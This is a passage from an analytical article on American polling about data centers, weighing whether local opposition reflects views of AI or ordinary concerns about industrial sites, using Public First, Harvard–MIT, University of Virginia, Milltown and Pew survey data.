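Public First then asked about building more of four things in America.

| What to build more of in America | Net support | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | +18 | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for storing government data | +11 | 37% | 26% |
| Office space for an American company's new AI laboratory | +5 | 34% | 29% |
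| Data centers for training AI models | −2 | 31% | 33% |

Support for data centers for banking and streaming was 42%, not the majority that ITIF describes. Support for data centers for training AI was 11 points lower and opposition was 9 points higher, so net support was 20 points lower. This gap varied between groups. The party rows in the next table show people who intended to vote for that party in the midterms.

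| Group | Net support, banking and streaming | Net support, training AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | 20 |
| Democratic voters | +14 | −12 | 26 |
| Republican voters | +35 | +22 | 13 |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | 23 |

ITIF points out that the youngest adults switch from support to opposition, as Democrats do. However, their drop is only three points larger than the overall drop, so age may have little to do with the switch. Redfin's May survey found younger people less opposed to a local AI data center than older people, with 42% of Gen Z and 65% of baby boomers against it.

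How reliable these drops are depends partly on whether each respondent rated all four items or a random quarter of the sample saw each one. ITIF did not specify this in its release, but it listed the items under one question, which suggests that everyone rated all four. If so, respondents could see that only the data center's purpose changed, and may have exaggerated a preference they would barely have shown otherwise. Splitting the sample would have avoided that problem but left only about 500 people per version. The margin of error on a difference in net support would then be about ±10 points, still well below 20. But each party would have had fewer than 200 voters per version, and chance could easily explain why Democrats' drop was 13 points larger than Republicans'.

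Location is a more plausible explanation than purpose for the gap between the −2 for AI data centers and the −20 in the list of local projects. The −2 was for America as a whole, while the −20 was for the respondent's own community. If purpose explained the gap, people would have to like a data center 18 points better when they hear that it will train AI. In Global Strategy Group's poll, asking about the community instead of the country was enough to cut net support by 18 points.

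In the national questions, people could have preferred data centers for banking to those for AI for reasons other than distrust of AI. Nearly everyone uses online banking or stores photos, while training a model may sound like it benefits only the company doing it. Respondents may also have pictured AI data centers as bigger buildings that use more water and power. Support also varied between purposes that don't involve AI, with data centers for government records scoring seven points below those for banking.

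The AI laboratory is better evidence that AI itself puts people off. An office needs no special supply of water or electricity, so the physical demands of a data center can't explain why net support for AI offices was only +5. An ordinary office complex scored +10 even in the respondent's own community, where projects are usually less welcome. Some people may have been reacting to the words "tech company" rather than to AI.

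### Why mentioning AI made so little difference

By contrast, mentioning AI had made almost no difference in Change Research's April test on 2,702 registered voters. The version that didn't mention AI described data centers only as facilities that "store information and process data".

| Place in the question | Wording | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | with AI | 35% | 55% | −20 |
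| Across the United States | without AI | 37% | 51% | −14 |
| Local area | both versions | 25–26% | 65% | about −40 |
| Property near home | both versions | 17–18% | 73–74% | about −56 |

If Change Research assigned half the voters to each version at random, the margin of error on the six-point national difference is about ±7 points. The true effect could then be between zero and about 13 points, still less than Public First's 20.

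The two findings can both be right, because the surveys made different comparisons. Change Research compared mentioning AI with not mentioning it. AI data centers also store information and process data, so voters given the version without AI could still have assumed the building was for AI. Public First compared AI with banking. If most people already think of AI when they hear "data center", mentioning AI gives them no new information, but mentioning banking changes the use they have in mind.

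Some evidence suggests that people do assume a new data center will run AI. *What Americans Think About AI and the Data Centers Powering It*, by the market research firm Reach3 Insights, reports that 71% of respondents knew AI requires data centers. Only 49% knew this about cloud file storage and 40% about streaming films and television. However, Reach3 surveyed people in ZIP codes with existing or proposed data centers, where AI's role may be better known than elsewhere. Respondents could also know that AI needs data centers without assuming that a new one will run AI.

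In the Global Strategy Group and Change Research polls, net support was roughly 20 points lower when the question was about the community rather than the country. If the same drop applied to Public First's results, a local data center for banking would score about −2 and a local one for AI about −22. Public First's local question named no purpose, and the result was −20, much closer to the estimate for AI. The 20-point adjustment comes from polls with other samples and answer options, but it would have to be far off for banking to be the better match.

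Democratic and Republican voters were 8 points apart in their opposition to data centers for banking and 17 points apart for AI. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Donald Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of home in a July Public First poll for Politico. That 20-point gap is closer to the one for AI. Changing the purpose from banking to AI in Public First's survey affected Democrats most, but in Change Research's test, their support for construction across the country was 23–24% whichever version they saw.

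Another possibility is that mentioning AI makes some people more supportive and others less, and the effects cancel out. In March, the research firm Escalent surveyed 3,417 people in 13 states where companies are building many data centers. Its report, *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026), found that 26% said learning that a local data center supported AI would make them more supportive, 25% said it would make them less supportive and 43% said it would make no difference. People are poor judges of what would change their minds, and the 43% probably includes many who already assumed the AI connection. Still, the average effect could be near zero even if half the public reacts to AI.

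In a January test by Politico, half of adults supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. When the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers, support was 21 points lower among both Harris voters (28% versus 49%) and undecided midterm voters (15% versus 36%). Because that wording introduced Trump and AI models together, the test can't separate their effects.

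### A test that would separate the explanations

A survey experiment could ask three random groups about a data center in their community. One group would read only "a data center", another "a data center for training AI models", and the third "a data center for banking and photo storage, which will not run AI". If people already assume data centers are for AI, the first two groups should give similar answers and the third should be much more favorable. The first two groups should also look alike on average if AI's positive and negative effects cancel out. In that case, mentioning AI would lower support among its critics and raise it among its enthusiasts, which the survey could detect by asking respondents beforehand how they feel about AI. With 500 people per group, the margin of error on a difference in net support would be about ±10 points. Halving it would take about 2,000 per group.

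The experiment would also need to control for what people assume about electricity and water use. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a German study, used a suitable method. In its conjoint experiment, respondents evaluated project descriptions whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. These features included who operated the data center, its energy source and its effect on electricity prices. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial price increase. Mentioning digital sovereignty before the question increased support only marginally. If researchers added the data center's purpose as a feature, they could compare an AI data center with a banking data center that used the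 same amount of water and had the same effect on bills.

### Whether opposition reflects worry about AI in general

Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, accepts that water and energy use matter but says the rise in opposition "is reflecting growing concern about AI in general", a broader claim than the purpose test result. He thinks developers face an argument about how fast to move on AI rather than the usual local resistance to a large building.

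Change Research's trend supports him on the last point. If ordinary local resistance were driving the change, support for nearby construction should have fallen much faster than support for construction elsewhere, but it didn't.

| Net support | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | +51 | +3 | −17 |
| Local area | +25 | −16 | about −40 |
| Property near home | −3 | −41 | about −56 |

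Net support fell by 68 points nationally and by about 65 locally over those 13 months. People always preferred data centers to be somewhere else, but they also turned against data centers far from where they live. AI could explain that, and so could electricity prices, which people may expect to rise wherever data centers are built. In December, 65% of voters told Change Research they were very concerned about what data centers would do to energy prices. Fewer were very concerned about the reliability of the grid (55%) or about water, land and other local resources (51%).

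The slides in Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) support Wride more directly. People who think AI is bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers than others were. Separate percentages can't show this individual-level association. These people also tended to be more negative in general, but the gap was far wider for data centers, so general negativity is less likely to explain the association. Reach3 found a related pattern among people living near existing or proposed sites, where 43% of AI users and 12% of non-users supported a local data center. Both results link views on data centers to opinions or use of AI, but not to support for AI regulation.

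Yet in the same slides, resources are the top worry, especially among people inclined to oppose a data center. When respondents chose what kind of data center they would build, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*, two of the most popular policies were making data centers pay their full electricity costs and giving residents a binding local vote. A permanent statewide ban had lower net support, at +20. Someone who mainly wanted to slow AI down would have more reason to support a ban than a rule about electricity costs, although people can support both.

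Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) suggests that AI is a common concern but not the leading one. In May, the firm asked 1,000 adults to pick from a list what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Higher energy or water prices came first (59%), then environmental harm (50%), job losses from AI or automation (44%) and AI changing society for the worse (37%). In Gallup's open-ended question, only 12% of opponents had mentioned jobs or AI replacing people. Verasight's figures are probably inflated because its list reminded people of AI, while some of Gallup's respondents may have cared about AI but not thought to mention it. The share of people for whom AI matters is likely between the two surveys' figures.

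The word "growing" has the weakest support. Public First asked its purpose question only in August, so the answers can't show that AI's share of the opposition has increased. According to its slides, negative sentiment about AI is rising from year to year. But the beliefs it found rising significantly between January and July were that data centers raise electricity bills, deplete the water supply and harm the planet. At the webinar, Wride himself described a stark shift in what people think data centers do to local areas. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose 12 points between spring and summer, while demand for AI regulation did not change.

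The August survey also limits how much of the local opposition could come from people who want AI to slow down. Anyone who opposes a local data center for that reason should also oppose building data centers to train AI elsewhere in America. Only 33% of adults did, while 46% opposed a data center in their community. At least 13% of adults, or more than a quarter of local opponents, therefore opposed a local data center but didn't object to the country building more AI data centers. Wanting AI to slow down could explain more of the opposition in Change Research's poll. In the version that mentioned AI, 55% opposed construction nationally and 65% opposed it locally, so as few as 15% of local opponents could have objected only to a local data center.

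## Harvard–MIT and University of Virginia: an industrial site or a judgment on AI

Researchers at Harvard and MIT and at the University of Virginia compared data centers with other large projects but reached opposite conclusions about what opponents object to. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard–MIT survey of November 2025, concluded that Americans judge a data center as they would any other big industrial site. A year later, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute concluded that Americans' views of data centers are a judgment on the AI industry.

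If Ansolabehere is right, people can oppose a data center without having any opinion of AI, and lower bills or a quieter building might win them over. But if the Virginia researchers are right, changing the building will do little to reduce opposition, and opponents are more likely to support restraints on AI.

### Four projects on one scale

The Harvard–MIT researchers scored each of their 1,000 respondents' answers from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, with .5 as neutral. The Salata Institute reports average scores of .61 for a warehouse for online orders, .57 for a car factory, .51 for a data center and .37 for a petrochemical plant. Axios reports 40% support and 32% opposition for the data center, compared with 23% and 52% for the petrochemical plant.

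Together, the scores and percentages give a rough idea of how strongly people felt. If the scale had five evenly spaced answers, the average score would be

$$0.5 + \frac{(S - O) + (s - o)}{4}$$

where $S$ and $O$ are the total shares in support and opposition, and $s$ and $o$ are the shares with strong views on each side. For the data center, a score of .51 means that strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by only about 4 points. For the petrochemical plant, the difference was about 23 points.

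Most respondents expected a data center to have both good and bad effects. Two thirds (66%) thought it would raise electricity prices, and 58% thought it would increase pollution. In each case, 8% expected a reduction. Nearly two thirds also expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. Fewer than 10% thought it would hurt either jobs or growth.

A petrochemical plant was much less popular than a data center, so people can clearly reject an industrial site for reasons unrelated to AI. Ansolabehere goes further and says that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby". The scores alone can't establish that, because two projects can get similar scores for different reasons. Better evidence would be a finding that the same expectations predict support equally well for all four projects, but the Salata Institute reports that analysis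 only for data centers.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, takes a view close to Ansolabehere's. It interprets earlier surveys and interviews as evidence of "conditional acceptance shaped by perceived costs, benefits, and local context", but notes that research on the subject is still limited.

### Why quality of life came out ahead of electricity prices

Ansolabehere tested the popular idea that electricity prices are the main reason for opposition. Support was 36 points higher among people who expected lower prices than among people who expected higher ones. That gap fell to roughly 18 points when he compared people with the same expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. The same method let him estimate the gap for each of the other expectations and compare them.

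Quality of life was the most important factor, but published accounts differ on by how much. Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support. The Salata Institute says it was "nearly three times" as important as anything else in the survey. Since the survey also included prices, the two figures can't both come from the same calculation. If importance means the size of the gap in support, the gap for quality of life would be between 36 and 54 points. Ansolabehere found the remaining factors about equally important, and he told Axios he was surprised that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices.

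The halved figure probably understates the effect of prices, because higher bills can themselves make life worse. Someone who worries about bills may say for that reason that a data center would lower the quality of life. Comparing only people who agree about quality of life then removes part of the effect of prices.

The other is that asking whether a project would make life in the community worse comes close to asking whether people want it at all. A respondent who objected to a data center because she feared AI or distrusted the company building it had no obvious way to say so among the five effects, and might well have answered that quality of life would suffer. So some of the weight Ansolabehere gives to quality of life could come from the attitudes that the Virginia researchers believe are behind the opposition.

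### One facility for each person

The Virginia researchers ran a survey experiment, described in Cole (2026), *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*. They recruited a politically representative sample of 809 adults and randomly assigned each person to judge a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. They asked how people would feel about having the facility built within 10 miles of home, and how much it would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country.

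Respondents also wrote down what came to mind as they considered the facility. They then rated how opportunistic its builder was, meaning how willing it was to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead.

| Facility | How welcome | Expected local benefit | Builder's opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution warehouse | Most | Highest | Lowest |
| Nuclear power plant | Second | In between | In between |
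| Data center | Third | Lowest | Highest |
| Landfill | Least | In between | In between |

Gallup had already found more opposition to a data center than to a nuclear plant, but it asked everyone about both, so people could have exaggerated the contrast. In Virginia's experiment, no one saw more than one facility, and the data center still drew more opposition than the nuclear plant. Only about 200 people saw each facility, so the margin of error on the difference between two facilities is about ±10 points, and the experiment alone would be weak evidence for a narrow gap between data centers and nuclear plants. Gallup's 18-point gap makes the result more believable.

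Jobs accounted for much of the warehouses' popularity. One in three people assigned to a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Of the roughly 200 people assigned to a data center, about 30 (15%) mentioned jobs, and about six of those doubted the promise of jobs. People assigned to a nuclear plant wrote mostly about safety and risk.

Data centers were also the only type of facility whose expected benefits rose from town to state to country. People expected little benefit for their town, but they rated data centers almost as beneficial to the country as nuclear plants.

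Cole attributes the opposition to anxiety about AI and to distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) says more bluntly that people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant, but that with data centers "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Maura Austin, as saying that people are "channeling" resistance into data centers.

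### What the warehouse comparison rules out

Cole explains that the researchers included warehouses because people associate both warehouses and data centers with Big Tech, through Amazon and AI respectively, but the two differ in resource use and permanent jobs. A general dislike of Big Tech should therefore count against both, so it can't explain why warehouses were the most welcome facility and data centers ranked near the bottom. The remaining explanations are jobs, resource use and AI itself, and the first two are ordinary complaints about an industrial site.

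Cole, who favors AI, is surprised that people trust warehouse builders so much more than data center developers. She suggests that AI infrastructure has replaced Amazon as the corporate villain. But the offense she describes is taking land and resources without offering jobs, which people could hold against a company in any industry.

The blogger Andy Masley also doubts the Big Tech explanation. He argues that if people opposed data centers to punish the companies behind them, they would dislike those companies about as much as the buildings. But in polling he cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta was 22%, though more people viewed Facebook favorably than unfavorably. People who wanted to reduce Amazon's power would also have good reason to oppose its warehouses, which are among the most popular buildings in the polls.

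Masley worries about the dangers of advanced AI but thinks many environmental complaints about data centers are mistaken, and he admits that a backlash built on such complaints would be convenient for him. He also reports contrary evidence from a poll in which a chip factory drew 11 points more opposition than a traditional factory, and an AI data center was less popular than a traditional data center. He suggests that some people may dislike AI itself, or may correctly assume that AI data centers are much larger.

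His approval figures contradict Virginia's findings on trust less directly than they seem to. People can like Google's search engine and still expect a developer working for Google to mislead the county board. Many data center developers are also companies that most residents have never heard of. The approval figures are good evidence against a general wish to punish technology companies, but weak evidence of how people expect a developer to behave in their town.

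### Whether the surveys measured views of AI

Ansolabehere found that quality of life mattered more than prices, pollution, jobs or growth. AI was not among the five effects he compared, so his results can't show whether opinions of AI also mattered, or how much.

Virginia's experiment has a different weakness in that it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The researchers randomized which facility people judged, so the differences between the four groups reflect everything people associate with each facility, including its size, purpose, hazards, jobs and owner. Expected benefits, comments about jobs and ratings of the builder are all opinions about the facility or the company. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers would have needed to ask two groups about the same building, telling one group it was for AI and the other it was for something else. Public First came closer to this comparison,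 finding net support 20 points lower for data centers that train AI than for those that handle banking and streaming, as ITIF reported.

The University of Virginia institute asked about AI more directly in its June survey of 3,200 adults. It asked how much each of five factors had influenced respondents' view of a local data center: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and "AI development". Close to 80% of opponents said they had considered all five, so AI played at least some part in most opponents' thinking.

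But close to 80% of supporters had considered all five as well. A factor that nearly everyone considers doesn't explain why some people oppose the data center and others support it, unless the two groups see it differently, which a count of factors doesn't show. The survey had also just told respondents that the data center would support AI, and it is easy to agree that a listed factor had an influence. In their own words, opponents most often wrote about water, resources and the environment. According to Masley, when Fox News asked voters in July for their primary reason, most also named the immediate effects of the buildings.

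The June answers are consistent with AI being a secondary reason for many people. They give less support to the idea that the building is just a stand-in for AI, because people who could write anything mostly wrote about the building.

### Why low local benefits fit both accounts

Cole reports that people's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town or city. She calls this typical of "NIMBYism" (from "not in my backyard"), in which people refuse a nearby project because they would bear its burdens while others got the benefits. Ansolabehere's account is very similar. A data center that brings few jobs and uses a lot of water would be unpopular for those reasons even if it were not used for AI.

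People expected less local benefit from a data center than from a landfill, but they still preferred the data center. They presumably dislike landfills because of smell and pollution, so they must be weighing harms as well as benefits, which the industrial account also predicts.

On average, people expected data centers to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants. This fits poorly with the view that opposition to data centers is a judgment on AI, since someone who condemns the whole AI industry would be unlikely to think its data centers do the country much good. Averages can hide a split between enthusiasts and critics, and a person may think AI is good for the economy but bad for society. Still, the results look more like those of a public that accepts AI but doesn't want to live near a data center.

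Distrust of developers looks like stronger evidence for Virginia's account, but it could result from low expected benefits. Cole herself writes that people see data center builders as opportunistic "because they aren't bringing local benefits." If so, a developer that brought 500 permanent jobs would be trusted more, whatever it planned to run on its computers. Distrust could also lower expected benefits, if people who already distrust AI companies don't believe their promises about jobs. The experiment can't show which came first because the researchers randomized neither trust nor benefits.

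The institute could learn more from its existing data by comparing support for different facilities among people who expect the same benefit to their town. If people who expected a moderate benefit still welcomed a data center much less than a warehouse, low expected benefits could not explain that remaining gap. The explanation would then be expected harm, opposition to AI, or both, and a question about harm would help to separate them.

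Virginia's question asks about a data center within 10 miles, which counts against the simplest version of the industrial account. A circle with that radius covers about 314 square miles, and most people living in it would never hear the data center's fans or meet its construction traffic. Those who oppose it anyway may be objecting to AI, but they may also be worried about electricity bills or a shared water supply, both of which can affect people well beyond 10 miles away. Some respondents may also have read "within 10 miles" as "nearby".

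### The months between the surveys

The institute began its series of studies in June 2026, so the Virginia experiment came at least seven months after the Harvard–MIT survey. Opinion changed a great deal in that time. Opposition in Heatmap's polls had reached 71% by May 2026, and Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports that 55% were strongly opposed.

Answer options alone can't easily explain the difference in strength of feeling. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about 4 points in the Harvard–MIT survey and by 41 points in Gallup's survey four months later. The Harvard–MIT survey offered a neutral midpoint, but few strong opponents are likely to have chosen it. Gallup's mention of AI and its earlier questions about the environment probably explain part of the difference.

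The two rankings don't conflict, however. Warehouses were the only other project in both surveys, and respondents to both preferred them to data centers. The Harvard–MIT survey didn't include nuclear plants or landfills, and the Virginia survey didn't include car factories or petrochemical plants. Warehouses' lead in support over data centers did grow over the following months, from 13 points in January to 18 in August in Public First's polls. People may have begun to single out data centers only after Ansolabehere finished his survey.

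If they did, the reason could still be industrial. In Pew's surveys, Kennedy found that the share of respondents who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose by 19 points between January and the summer. Based on Ansolabehere's analysis, a change like that should increase opposition. Opinions of AI moved much less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found them stable between spring and summer while local opposition rose by 12 points, and Masley points out that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

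The AI account could still be right if people who have disliked AI since 2023 learned only in 2026 that data centers run it. Their opinion of data centers would then have fallen while their opinion of AI stayed the same. If so, the link between the two opinions should have grown stronger over time, which pollsters could check by asking the same people about both in repeated surveys.

Expectations about jobs may have changed too. Nearly two thirds of Harvard–MIT's respondents expected a data center to create long-term jobs. In January, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) also found more positive than negative views of the effect on local jobs. In Virginia's later experiment, data centers ranked last for local benefits. The questions differ, though, so the results could differ even if nobody changed their mind. A person can expect a data center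 to create jobs and still think that 50 jobs are too few for a very large building.

### From distrust to AI regulation

Data center opponents don't necessarily want AI regulation, even if the Virginia researchers are right about distrust. The institute says opponents distrust developers, Big Tech and the federal government, and distrust of each has different implications for policy.

People who think a developer will break its promises have good reason to want enforceable ones. They might ask for a contract with penalties, published figures on water use, or a local vote before construction. They can also try to stop the project, and in May 40% of adults told Verasight that they would consider signing a petition against a data center in their community. All of these measures concern the site, so a company could comply with them all and still train any model it liked.

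Distrust of technology companies is closer to a wish for regulation, but the regulation could concern privacy, monopolies or children's use of social media. Masley also doubts that people mean much when they tell pollsters that technology companies need more regulation, because he expects them to say the same of almost any major industry. Pollsters could test this by asking the same question about banks, drug companies and farming. If about as many people wanted more regulation of those industries, their answers about technology would be weak evidence of their views on AI in particular.

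Distrust of the federal government could reduce support for AI regulation. Some people may distrust it because it has promoted data centers, and would welcome a government that was tougher on the industry. Others may not want federal officials to have power over AI, and would prefer state laws or a county ban on construction. An overall measure of distrust would combine both groups even though they disagree about a federal AI law.

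The institute could use its experiment to test for a direct link. After people judged their assigned facility, it could ask all of them whether the government should require safety tests before companies release their most capable AI models. Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average, so if more people said yes after judging a data center than after judging a landfill, thinking about a local data center must have raised support for the rule. With about 200 people per facility, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 10 points, but with 2,000 it could detect one of about 3 points.

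## Milltown Partners: distance from a site and attitudes to AI

In June 2026, the advisory firm Milltown Partners published a survey and argued from it that opposition to data centers is mostly about AI and the companies behind it. If the main complaints were noise and construction traffic, which bother only people who live nearby, opposition should be concentrated around existing and planned sites, whereas people can dislike AI anywhere.

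Milltown questioned 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and 20. Axios reports that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, which leaves 28% on neither side. Heatmap found 71% opposition that month, but it asked a different question and had far fewer undecided voters. In Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new construction, 16% opposed it, 27% took neither side and 8% didn't know.

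At least 15% of voters (49 − 34) therefore wanted a moratorium but did not oppose a data center near their own home. They make up nearly a third of the moratorium's supporters, and all of them could be among the 28% who took no side on a local data center. Axios suggests that a moratorium could force companies to answer questions about costs, water use and who benefits. Someone who is undecided about a local data center could reasonably support a pause for that purpose.

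Milltown Partners interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, which *Behind the Backlash* (2026) describes as states where companies are building data centers and important elections are taking place. The extra interviews make the estimates for each state more precise, but they improve the national estimates less because voters from those states should be given less weight in the national total. This may be why the survey's margin of error is ±3 points. With equal weights, 6,872 people would give ±1.2 points, and about 1,070 would be enough for ±3.

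Milltown advises leading AI companies and advertises the report as a guide to "the messages most likely to move public opinion". A communications firm can sell more work if opposition comes from attitudes than if it comes from dry wells and power lines. But the finding that the public's problem is with AI is unlikely to have pleased its clients. A bigger reason for caution is that little of the evidence is public.

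### What the 8% figure leaves out

The most widely reported result is that only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. If that 8% dropped their objections, total opposition would fall only from 34% to about 31%.

To tell whether living near a data center affects people's opinions, we need to know, besides this figure, how many supporters have one nearby. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 500 oppose a local data center and 500 support one. Among the opponents, 40 (8%) know of a data center near home. The table shows what happens as the number of supporters who know of one changes.

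| Supporters who know of one nearby | Opposition among people who know of one | Opposition among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (8%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 460 of 920 (50%) |
| 10 (2%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 460 of 950 (48%) |
| 120 (24%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 460 of 840 (55%) |

A newspaper could report in all three cases that only 8% of opponents know of a data center near home. Yet in the second row neighbors are far more opposed than everyone else, and in the third they are far less opposed. The general rule is

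$$\text{opposition among neighbors} = \text{overall opposition} \times \frac{\text{share of opponents who are neighbors}}{\text{share of everyone who are neighbors}}$$

Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, a Fortune article, reports that 23% of all respondents thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. If 8% is correct both for opponents and for everyone, opposition among people who knew of a nearby data center was also about 34%, or between 30% and 39% allowing for rounding. That would be imprecise evidence that neighbors are no more opposed than other people. But Bove doesn't comment on the 8% being the same for both groups, and he may have applied the opponents' figure to everyone by mistake.

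He also writes that only 8% of opponents "actually live near one", but living near a data center is different from knowing that it's there. Many data centers are plain buildings that people drive past without recognizing. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (April 2026) reports that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. Either Milltown's respondents had a much shorter distance in mind, or most people with a data center nearby don't know about it.

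Knowing exactly how many respondents live near a data center wouldn't settle whether opposition is a case of "not in my backyard". Milltown asked about a data center near the respondent's home, so people with none nearby had to imagine living near one. Local campaigns usually start before anything has been built, so someone who lives 50 miles from the nearest data center and opposes one at the end of their street is reacting as a neighbor would.

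### Are attitudes to AI a better indicator?

Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* reports Milltown's broader claim that attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than living near a data center. It also quotes Milltown's statement that opposition is "not primarily driven by proximity". This is a stronger claim, because an indicator of opposition need not be a cause of it.

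The statistics behind the claim are not public. Milltown provides its full report only to people who fill in a contact form. Neither its web page nor the press coverage reports how much more opposed AI's critics were than its admirers, how much more opposed neighbors were than other people, or how Milltown compared the two gaps.

The method matters because few people said they had a data center nearby. One common measure of how well a trait predicts opposition is the correlation. For a trait that people either have or lack, it equals

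$$r = d\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $d$ is the gap in opposition between people with and without the trait, $p$ is the share of people who have it, and $q$ is overall opposition. Suppose that 8% of voters are neighbors and are 20 points more opposed than everyone else, while half of voters dislike AI and are 12 points more opposed than the other half. With overall opposition at 34%, the correlation is 0.11 for being a neighbor and 0.13 for disliking AI. Attitudes to AI would then be the "stronger indicator", although having a data center nearby goes with a much bigger difference in opinion.

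Errors in measuring distance would bias the comparison in the same direction. People can report their own opinion of AI much more reliably than the location of an unmarked building. If Milltown counted as neighbors only those who knew of a nearby data center, it put many actual neighbors in the other group, which would normally make the two groups look more alike. But people who already dislike data centers may be more likely to find out about one, which would exaggerate the effect of living nearby.

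Other pollsters have published better evidence for the part of Milltown's claim that concerns AI. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 36% of Americans supported a data center in their community, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Among people with a favorable view of AI, 52% supported one and 21% opposed one. If 40% of respondents viewed AI favorably, then about 25% of the other respondents supported a data center and 39% opposed one. The gap in net support between the two groups would be about 45 points, compared with 20 points between Republicans (+15) and Democrats (−5).

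Public First (2026) similarly concluded, from its finding about people who think AI is bad for society, that opposition is not "straightforward 'NIMBYism' alone". Both findings are individual-level associations, and they make it likely that Milltown found one too. But neither compares the effects of AI attitudes and distance. Cole also concluded from the Virginia experiment that proximity wasn't the main problem, but that experiment doesn't make the comparison either, because it asked everyone about a facility within 10 miles.

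### People who live near a data center

Pew made a more useful comparison of distance, using an industry database of the locations of more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 planned ones. In its January survey of 8,512 adults, it compared the answers of people who lived within five miles of any of these sites with everyone else's. About 42% of Americans live that close to an operating or planned data center, including 4% who are near only a planned one.

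The two groups had similar views of how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. They were also about equally likely to have heard at least a little about data centers. Pew's article doesn't give percentages for the two groups, but with roughly 3,600 people in one and 4,900 in the other, even a gap of a few points should have been visible.

How much people had heard about data centers made much more difference to their opinions than where they lived. Pew Research Center found that 67% of adults who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. For the quality of life nearby, the figures were 51% and 35%. People who had heard a lot were more likely to be men, college graduates and well off, so the information may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern suggests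 that most people were forming their opinions from other people or from the news, which reaches them wherever they live.

Pew's comparison has several weaknesses as a test of neighbors' reactions. For one, Pew asked what effects people think data centers have, not whether they support building one. Two people can agree that a data center raises bills and creates jobs but disagree about whether to allow it.

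A five-mile radius also covers a large area. If people were spread evenly around a single data center, only 1% of those within five miles would live within half a mile, where the noise is worst. Even if all of them were furious, the group's average would change by no more than a point. Pew's result is therefore good evidence about people in the same part of town as a data center, but tells us very little about those who live across the road from one.

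People who live near data centers also differ from everyone else in ways that could hide an effect of living nearby. Bove writes that companies tend to build where public policy is forgiving. If residents there started out more favorable to data centers and then became less so, they might now look average. Politics could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Pew found that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, which tend to vote Democratic, and Democrats viewed data centers more negatively than Republicans did. In January, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment. Following the same residents from before a project was announced until after it opened would avoid both problems.

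People who will live near future data centers may also differ from those who live near current ones. Two thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, and 39% are in counties that don't have any yet. The opinion of a city resident who has lived for years near a data center in an office park is a poor guide to how a farming county will react to a much larger one. Pew also made its comparison before opinion worsened during 2026, which Kennedy reports happened nationally, so the gap between people who live near data centers and those who live farther away may have changed since.

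### Long-time neighbors in northern Virginia

Virginia has 398 operating data centers, more than any other state, and another 287 planned. In *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* (September 2026), Fengxiu Zhang of George Mason University and Saba Siddiki of Syracuse University report that northern Virginia residents who have lived with data centers for many years are resisting new ones, which suggests that people don't get used to data centers by living with them.

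The Spokesman-Review reports that 51% of Loudoun County voters in a Post-Schar School poll thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, even though local leaders credit the large revenue from data centers with holding down property taxes.

This is good evidence against the idea that people come to accept data centers as they get used to them. It doesn't show that neighbors are more opposed than other people. Testing that would require asking the same questions of similar people who live far from any data center. Residents of northern Virginia also face an unusual decision. Someone who would have accepted the first ten data centers may reasonably refuse the next, and a national poll can't distinguish that person from someone who wants none.

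Zhang and Siddiki add that the residents want specific rules for data centers, on topics including zoning, underground power lines, water use, electricity costs and government transparency. Nearly all of these concern the sites and the officials who approve them, not AI models.

### Who supports data centers

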